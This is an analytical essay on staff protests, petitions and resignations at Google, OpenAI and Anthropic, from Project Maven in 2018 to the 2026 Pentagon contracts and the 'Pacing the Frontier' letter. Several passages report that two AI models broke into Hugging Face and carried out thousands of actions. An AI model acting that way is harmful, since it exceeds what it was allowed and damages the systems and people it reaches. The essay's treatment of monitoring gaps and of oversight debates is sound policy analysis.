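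People outside Google also supported the campaign. In April, workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed a petition asking Google to cancel Maven. In May, Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, published the academics' letter. It had more than 90 signers when it opened, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and more than 700 by 1 June, according to The Intercept. The signers asked Google to end the contract, to promise not to develop military technologies, and not to let the personal data it held be used for military purposes.

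Kim thinks this letter had a "massive effect". One signer, Terry Winograd, had supervised the doctoral work of Google co-founder Larry Page, and Kim believes the letter put great pressure on Li, who was also a Stanford professor. This is partly a guess, because Kim did not hear the executives' private conversations, but Li's emails show how much she cared about the company's image.

About a dozen employees resigned. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, reports that their reasons ranged from ethics to a lack of transparency. Some objected to how the company had responded, including one who said they had become "less and less impressed" with the way managers treated people's concerns.

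Disclosures about the contract's value made the mistrust worse. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published Black's emails, which put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and mentioned spending budgeted at $250 million a year as the program grew. The larger figure could be the budget for the whole program, since Black did not write how much would go to Google, though The Intercept took it to be Google's expected revenue. Either way, staff had good reason to feel misled. Kim says managers had described Maven as a one-off, but Black wrote that it was "directly related" to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

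### The decision of June 2018

On Friday 1 June, the day after the emails came out, Greene told her division there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ended in March 2019. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes her. Three people told Gizmodo that she also said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (2018) that Google hoped to head off a rebellion.

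This is better evidence of cause than exists for most petitions, because the executive who announced the decision gave the reason. But "backlash" covers both staff and press criticism, which are hard to separate because much of the coverage relied on leaked emails and on employees who talked to reporters. Kim called the decision a "huge surprise" and said that some organisers had been losing heart.

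The contract was also cheap to give up. It was worth $15 million to Google over 18 months, or $10 million a year, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the roughly $110 billion its parent company took in during 2017. If replacing a skilled engineer cost $500,000, an invented figure, a dozen resignations would cost $6 million, and losing one signer in forty would cost $50 million, more than three times the value of the contract. JEDI was worth far more, and Google was still pursuing it when Greene spoke.

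Google met only part of what its staff had asked for. It continued the project until the contract ran out instead of cancelling it immediately. The AI principles that Pichai published on 7 June were narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the signers wanted. Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", or surveillance tools that broke internationally accepted norms. It also said it would keep working with the military in other ways, as Castelino reported. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage for a human analyst might well have been allowed under these principles.

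The Center for Public Integrity reported that Maven's algorithms did not select targets or order strikes, and quoted a former Google employee who thought colleagues had heard the word "drones" and assumed it meant targeted killing. This is a fair criticism of some of the reaction, but the signers had conceded that the software would not launch weapons. They objected to what the military could do with it later. The platform that grew out of Maven now lets an officer pick a target and order a strike, so on that point the signers' forecast has held up better than Greene's assurance.

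### What the win left in place

Staff pressure kept Google out of Maven but did little to slow the program. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone footage work before Palantir became the main contractor. Amazon had competed for Maven in 2017 and, according to Black's emails, already handled some of the program's computing.

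The principles had some effect at first. Google dropped its bid for JEDI later in 2018, and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, credits the principles for that decision in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). They may not have been the only reason. Conger and Cameron had pointed out that Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud product for secret government data.

In February 2025 Google removed its bans on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, helped write the announcement and later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner points out in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that Google cannot have removed the bans and left its principles unchanged. Staff had asked for a policy that Google would "enforce", but Google wrote the policy itself and could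 therefore delete it.

One effect of the protest outlasted the pledge. *The New York Times*, quoted by Turner, reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away in 2018.

### What the companies did in 2026

"We Will Not Be Divided" began with nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. It grew to between 900 and 1,000 signers, all of whom had to prove where they worked. They wanted their leaders to insist on the two limits Anthropic was defending, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

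OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI's contract would contain the same limits Anthropic wanted, but some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who thought OpenAI's terms seemed to guarantee some protection against mass domestic surveillance. The signers thus got a weaker version of one of their two limits, and customers may deserve as much credit for it as the signers.

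At Google, Turner organised a petition, which he says about 250 colleagues signed, asking chief scientist Jeff Dean to press for similar limits. Dean joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing over being labelled a "supply-chain risk". They argued that punishing Anthropic would harm the whole American industry, even though their employers stood to win business that Anthropic lost. A judge later described the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but there is no evidence that the brief persuaded her.

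The brief reached the Pentagon. A former official told *The New York Times* that Google employees' signatures had added to fears that the company might back out again. Turner, who had recruited Dean and several others, takes some credit for the hesitation, but Google signed less than six weeks after the report appeared.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) says the group included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, so the employees argued that refusing was the only guarantee against misuse. According to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026), they also asked Google to disclose existing contracts and create an ethics board with employee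 members.

Google signed within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The deal allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini, Google's AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters if the government asked. The protest letter grew to about a thousand signatures, and Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

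| Staff action in 2026 | Number | What the employer did |
|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February | 900 to 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | OpenAI made a deal, then promised to renegotiate parts; Google signed two months later |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, February | About 250 at Google | Dean backed Anthropic in court; Google accepted no binding limits |
| Court brief for Anthropic, March | More than 30 at Google and OpenAI | Google filed no brief of its own |
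| Letter against classified work, April | More than 600 at Google, later about 1,000 | Google signed the same day |
| Union bid at DeepMind in the UK, from May | About 1,000 staff in the proposed group | Google declined voluntary recognition |

The union bid is the main new effort since May. AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that Google declined a request from two unions to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" but offered to meet them through a public mediation service. The talks did not satisfy the unions, and on 12 November they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

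Winning recognition would not settle the dispute that started the campaign. Recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holiday but not Pentagon contracts, so Google could recognise the unions and still refuse to discuss its military work with them. Redwine and Tan, two organisers who write mainly about American unions, argue in *The Perils of Delayed Conflict* (2026) that recognition drives encourage workers to put off the fights that give them power. The DeepMind campaign fits their argument, because six months after the request the staff had neither recognition nor a change to the contract. Recognition would still give them a protected way to organise, which Google's engineers lacked in 2018 and later turned out to need.

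### The parts of leverage

Several things that helped the Maven campaign had weakened by 2026, though not all of them.

| Part of leverage | Google in 2018 | Google in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | Engineers in general were hard to replace | A few star researchers are; layoffs and automation have weakened the rest |
| Credible threat to leave | About a dozen resigned before the decision | Most known resignations came after the deal |
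| Internal channels | Open social network, mailing lists, heated company meetings | Network and many lists closed; staff use chat and Signal |
| Rival ready to take the contract | Amazon and others | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had all signed |
| Common knowledge of who objects | Signature counts and votes that all staff could see | A public list across two companies, but many staff unaware of the deal |

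Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that it depended on a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore focused on Dean, whose exit he thought would be a disaster for the Gemini project. He avoided organizing a larger group because he thought Pichai could break it up by offering some members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million.

Whether he is right depends partly on how many people must hold firm. Suppose ten star employees threaten to resign, and each has an 80% chance of turning down the bonus. If the threat works only when all ten hold firm, it works about 11% of the time. If seven are enough, it works about 88% of the time. These figures assume they decide independently, which they probably wouldn't, because each would find it harder to leave after seeing a colleague take the money. A single indispensable person who is equally likely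 to refuse the bonus would hold firm 80% of the time, but the plan fails if that person doesn't want to make the threat. Turner never learned of any sign that Dean had made such a threat.

Many of the most valuable researchers are hard to replace, but they use that leverage for purposes other than protest. In August, staff told Fortune (2026) that colleagues were leaving DeepMind because of cash offers from rivals, sinking morale and the lure of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. When people leave for those reasons, a company has reason to raise pay but not to drop a contract.

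Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven and is not the reporter of the same surname, said Google had learned from the episode and shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. Turner instead posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and privately invited them to sign the petition. This worked on a small scale, with more than 125 people reacting. But a DeepMind researcher told the reporter that some colleagues did not know about the April letter, which would have been almost impossible with the Maven letter.

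A rival's interest in the work matters less than people often assume. Google gave up Maven in 2018 although Amazon wanted it. By 2026, refusal had more serious consequences. Google lost about $10 million a year and perhaps some goodwill by refusing Maven, whereas Anthropic lost government contracts over its refusal, and the Pentagon labeled it a security risk. Google has large government contracts and could reasonably fear the same. This is probably the most important difference between 2018 and 2026, and staff could not have removed it by organizing on an internal mailing list.

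The Next Web (2026) observes that the 2018 campaign concerned one contract, while the 2026 campaign concerned nearly all of Google's AI. An engineer who objected to Maven could ask to work on something else, but someone who improves Gemini improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon.

"We Will Not Be Divided" created common knowledge among its signers that staff at both companies objected. But the executives who would sign or refuse a deal most needed assurance about the other company, and Pichai could not learn from a staff letter what Altman would do. He found out when OpenAI made its deal, and from then on everyone knew that a rival had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

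It's also possible that each signer had no less leverage in 2026, and that there were fewer signers. About 5% of the workforce signed the Maven letter, and about 0.5% signed the April one. But the Maven campaign had two months to build support before Google decided, while the April signers had a few hours. Google's secrecy about the negotiations therefore accounts for some of the effect that people attribute to layoffs.

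### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. But if the people who care most leave first, the organisation loses those who would have complained most effectively.

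In 2018 resignations and protest at Google reinforced each other. A dozen resignations could not have hurt the company much, but thousands of signers had warned that the contract would make it harder to keep talent, and the resignations suggested that they meant it. The organisers kept a list of people who had resigned so that colleagues would notice the departures.

Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI in March 2026 came closer to affecting a decision than most. She had led hardware and robotics there since November 2024. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Because she objected partly to haste, OpenAI could partly address her complaint by reopening the contract. It did so, although customers were leaving at the same time.

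Turner tried to change Google's course for four months before he left. Besides the petition and the court brief, he wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body, with a yearly report to Google's AI staff on any decision to override that body. He sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to people who reported to them and never gave him an assessment. He left on 9 June without another job. He had refused to talk to the press while employed, so most people learned of the proposal only because he resigned, and by then it was too late to affect the contract.

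Other Google staff followed. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined to work on electrical grids and had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She urged her colleagues to "stay human". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to. As far as outsiders can tell, Google has not changed the contract in response.

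Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues. He had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner praised him for honouring it, while admitting that no public information tied his departure to the Pentagon. An employer can learn very little from a resignation without a stated reason. Dean may have left on principle, but someone who only wanted to start a company would have done the same.

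Some resignations that year were about the danger of AI itself. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His appears to be the resignation that ABC News linked to the companies' agreement on a slower pace. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Robinson was unusually well placed to give this warning because outsiders rely on those reports to judge OpenAI's models. Unlike the employees who left Google over an existing deal, Coxon and Robinson were not trying to stop a single contract, so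 their warnings could still be useful after they left.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio went further and asked safety-minded staff in general to quit. A public call like this might help with the coordination problem, since each person thinking of leaving learns that others are too. A company that lost most of its safety staff in a month would have trouble testing its models and reassuring its customers.

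If only a few concerned employees leave, their departure could weaken protest from within, as Hirschman worried. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would sign a letter against a dangerous release. If half of those 100 leave and people without such worries replace them, the next letter would draw 50 names. Outsiders would see half as much concern inside the company, although the danger had not changed.

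### The case for staying

Hirschman noticed that leaving works poorly when the harm reaches everyone. A customer who dislikes a car can solve the problem by buying another. An engineer who thinks her company's AI could cause a catastrophe would be exposed to it even if she quit, so she has a reason to stay as long as she can make the outcome even slightly better. She may also know that her replacement would care less.

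Staff who stay also keep their access. Dean's signature on the court brief worried Pentagon officials because he was Google's chief scientist at the time. Turner could petition 250 colleagues and write to Hassabis because he worked there. Turner also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, which is some evidence that insiders can still block a project.

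Hassabis made a similar argument about his own role. He had tried to get DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. He told his biographer that he then worked on building trust and having a seat at the table, so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat for the Pentagon deal, which contained no binding limits, and asks when his influence would win such a provision if it could not win one there.

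That is a reasonable challenge, but one contract is a small sample, and the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic any limits at all. Turner also infers from the missing limits that Dean never threatened to resign. This inference is weak because Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal. If so, Google could only sign without binding limits or walk away, and a failed threat would have led to the same contract as no threat.

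Turner argues more convincingly that when people sign a pledge and then remain at a company that seems to break it, managers learn that they can ignore the next one. The 2018 pledge made staying especially easy. Its signers promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, but they named no event that would make them resign, so each could decide that a contract for "any lawful purpose" did not break the pledge.

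## When company leaders sign the same letter

The researchers who took the 2018 pledge made a promise about their own work. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter to the US government, contained no promises from its signatories and no requests to their employers. Some of their companies' leaders also signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

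### The statement and its signers

*Pacing the Frontier* is fewer than 200 words long. It starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that AI would improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. The signers' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

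Some signers added personal comments, which are better evidence than the statement because they describe what the signers see at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the coding, infrastructure and experiment design every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote code a year earlier and now only gives Claude instructions. Xerxes Dotiwalla, a Google employee, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it "will keep behaving well when it matters".

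The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, probably had a large influence on the letter's timing. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) calls this almost certainly the main catalyst, and notes that Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the intruder over two and a half days.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck. They allowed anonymous signatures that showed only the signer's employer. On the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, a few of the signers counted as named gave only one name, such as "Jun" at Google, and one well-known OpenAI employee signed under the online pseudonym roon. thezvi quotes roon as saying that the organisers had received a real name but decided the pseudonym was cooler. The letter does not explain how the organisers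 checked that signers worked where they claimed to.

Of the launch-day signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Most were technical staff, but they also included a recruiter and someone who sells to government customers. Later signers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company. thezvi thought the only conspicuous absence was Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

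The organisers had collected most of the names before the public knew about the letter. Rumours of a petition spread on the morning of 28 July, and by the afternoon it was online with more than 1,100 signatures. Only about 190 more people signed in the next five days.

### What a leader's signature changes

A company can hardly punish an engineer for signing a text that its chief executive also signed. But this protection was uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter only after it was online, so most of their employees who signed did so without a public promise of support. ABC7 reported that Meta declined CNN's request for comment and Google did not immediately respond. An engineer at either company could see senior colleagues on the list but did not know the company's position. This may explain some of the anonymous signatures. Others may have come from people who feared online abuse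 or a future employer's opinion.

Leaders' approval probably also leads more staff to sign. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, and its staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, according to a tally that thezvi reproduced. But Anthropic also attracts more people who already worry about AI. And about a tenth of its staff signed, far fewer than would be expected if they had only been waiting for their leaders' approval.

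An employee's signature is weaker evidence of danger when signing carries little risk. In the invented workforce used earlier, an employee would sign with probability 0.30 if the danger were real and 0.10 if it were not. Suppose the chief executive's signature raises these to 0.50 and 0.35, because some employees now sign to agree with the boss. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4, so one employee's signature raises an outsider's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to only 14%, instead of 25%.

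Amodei's signature was no surprise. According to Axios, Anthropic had in early June become the first leading company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. That month Amodei (2026) also wrote, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the modest policies safety advocates, including Anthropic, had promoted so far were "not enough". Zhao's signature was more informative, because Meta had taken no public position for him to follow.

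Leaders' signatures matter more politically than as evidence. In 1945, the War Department could dismiss the dissenters by pointing to the Scientific Panel, whose members had advised against the dissenters' position. In 2026, officials could not say that the people running the laboratories disagreed with their staff. One reader of thezvi's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, wrote that a credible public signal gives policymakers "cover" to do more.

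Another reader thought the letter would fail because it was aimed at the wrong people. This reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff forced the board to bring back Sam Altman in 2023. The objection is serious because once managers have signed, staff lose the people they could most easily embarrass, and any demand on the companies would have been a demand on some of the signers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI, which helped word the letter, kept such a demand out, but the companies endorsed a letter that required nothing of them.

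### Why a mild request drew more signers

In 2018 Google's staff told their chief executive to cancel a contract, and in 2024 the right-to-warn signers asked companies to commit to four principles. The July signers instead asked the US government to "support" an effort to "develop" tools that might be used later. The government could fully grant this request by paying for research, without any company slowing its model training.

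People with very different views on slowing AI development signed the letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated near-term slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

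thezvi credits the wording for this breadth. The organisers separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, chose "pace" over "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. Szilard had made a similar trade in 1945 by softening his final petition. With such a text, outsiders can safely conclude that all the signers favour preparation. They cannot count how many want a slowdown now, because Hadfield's signature and Carroll's look the same on the list.

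The statement also leaves out most of what a government would need to act. The signers did not name an event that should trigger a slowdown or say who would decide whether it had happened. They did not mention China, although few people think a slowdown could last without China's participation. thezvi cites the policy analyst Tim Fist, who pointed out that they did not specify an intervention or give evidence that would convince lawmakers of the risk. thezvi thought adding either would have been a serious mistake, presumably because each detail would have reduced the number of signers.

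Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, called the statement "a far cry from real candor". He objected most to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He also found the opening line, that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed", far too weak. He said experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that engineers with such a disagreement about a bridge would close it. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to "stop" before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed on the merits but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers.

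Some signers were as blunt as Soares in their comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry is trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Amodei would presumably not have signed the statement if it had included her sentence. Personal comments let the organisers publish views like hers without requiring other signers to accept them, but only 76 of the 1,171 signers had left a comment by 29 July.

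### The response from July to November

OpenAI endorsed the petition cautiously, saying that "at some point in the future" progress might become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and wanted tools that included the ability to slow development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, noted that many of the same companies had backed openness only days before. Nvidia and Microsoft had led an industry letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed that letter after a short delay, but Anthropic did not.

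The administration was already intervening in the industry, though not in the way the signers wanted. According to Nolan, it had spent two months restricting new models with few rules or explanations. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The signers presented their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which thezvi read as a pitch to the White House. The AI Daily Brief thought the signers were naive about who makes AI policy. It said policy depended on a few officials and the president's mood that day.

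State politicians were the first to respond. In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement in which the lead lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. The July signers had instead asked the government to go first, though John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder whose name heads the July list, wrote beside his signature that companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

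Antitrust rules hamper coordination among competitors, however, as Stephanie Chan of Google noted in her comment. Companies that agree to produce less usually break those rules, and a judge might not accept the product's danger as a defense. This is a good reason to involve the federal government, which could grant an exemption or impose the limits itself.

The companies' leaders soon became more specific. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Pachocki's warning that alignment and monitoring were not yet good enough at any company for it to keep going at full speed much longer and still act responsibly. This criticism of current practice, including his own company's, gave outsiders more information than his signature had. He made it within days of the release of OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

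On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the other big companies endorsed the idea the same day. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists among his proposals placing independent evaluators inside the companies and coordinating safety standards among developers and governments. President Trump pushed back. AI companies signed an accord with the White House that month, but it was a domestic promise about testing, and the July signers had asked for an international effort.

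In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. The July statement had left out these details, and including them lost him support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

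### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is normal, because the firms in an industry care far more about its rules than the public does.

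When regulation protects large companies from competition, it usually does so through cost. If outside tests and resident evaluators cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half and might never enter the market. In July, critics, including some quoted by The AI Daily Brief, also accused incumbents of trying to keep out new competitors. The policy analyst Adam Thierer found it outrageous that America's two leading AI companies wanted global limits on the whole industry.

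Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains if everyone stops advancing. Karpf concluded that the industry should not be allowed to police itself, not that regulation was a bad idea.

Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on which companies it binds, and the July signers did not specify that. California imposes its heaviest duties only on the largest developers, and a similar federal law would spare the start-up in the example from those duties. Delaying use of the strongest models would slow the leaders most and give rivals time to catch up. Altman and Musk, whose companies compete with Amodei's, both responded favourably to his September essay. They would have had little reason to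 if the plan only protected Anthropic's lead, though all three could still gain by keeping newcomers out.

The better evidence for the charge comes from a proposal OpenAI published in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the company wanted Congress to write the main state AI laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. OpenAI would keep the obligations it already had but face no new ones from the states. That is a more obvious benefit to the company than anything in the July letter, and critics who were suspicious of the letter had some reason to read the two together.

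Other critics wanted the government to regulate only companies that ship unsafe models. This would be cheaper and less prone to regulatory capture, but it would not have covered part of the incident behind the letter, because one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Some signers shared Sacks's worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposed regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, the company Schulman co-founded, wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis would be worse.

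### Warning while racing

The other main criticism comes from people who take the danger more seriously than Sacks does. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. In July, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had mocked the letter's signers for asking the government to stop the work they were doing.

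The signers reply that no company can slow down alone, because its rivals would take the lead. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The table gives invented scores for company A when a rival, company B, faces the same choice, with higher scores being better.

| What the companies do | A's score if the winner of the race does well | A's score if racing endangers the winner too |
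|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 2 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the first column of scores, whatever B does, A does better by racing, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both companies race and get 1, although they could each get 3 by slowing down together. Promises don't help, because each company gains by breaking its own. They need someone to inspect them and punish cheating, which the "technical and governance tools" would have to provide. MIRI has found that anyone with enough information about a model can reproduce its internal calculations exactly. An inspector might rerun a sample of a company's work this way to check that it matches what the company declared.

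In the second column, A prefers to slow down if it is confident that B will. The companies then mainly need common knowledge that all of them want to slow down, and a public list of signatures could supply some of it. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped for this, writing that coordination becomes possible once people at the companies, in China as well as America, see that the others also think they need to slow down.

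The signers' comments often fit the second column, since someone who calls the race suicidal does not think the winner does well. But the companies' behaviour mostly fits the first column, since they kept releasing stronger models through the autumn, after all of their leaders had endorsed a slower pace. China makes agreement harder in either case. Christian Catalini, quoted by The AI Daily Brief, asked why China would wait if the American companies paced themselves. An agreement without China may give American companies no more than the slower runner's score of 0.

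The reply is also weaker for small steps than for large ones. OpenAI paused some of its model training on its own after the Hugging Face break-in and remained a leading company. A company can also admit evaluators or publish its test results without waiting for others. Amodei seems to accept this, since his November essay has a section on steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards the principles he wanted in law.

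He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". In his view the danger depends on who builds the technology and how carefully, so a cautious company at the frontier makes everyone safer. His critics can answer that another strong competitor gives the others, including the careless ones, a reason to hurry. Outsiders can't easily measure which effect is larger, but they could learn something if a company kept to the wait of 60 to 90 days before any law required it, while its rivals went ahead. That company would be making a sacrifice for its warning, which nobody had to do to sign the July letter.
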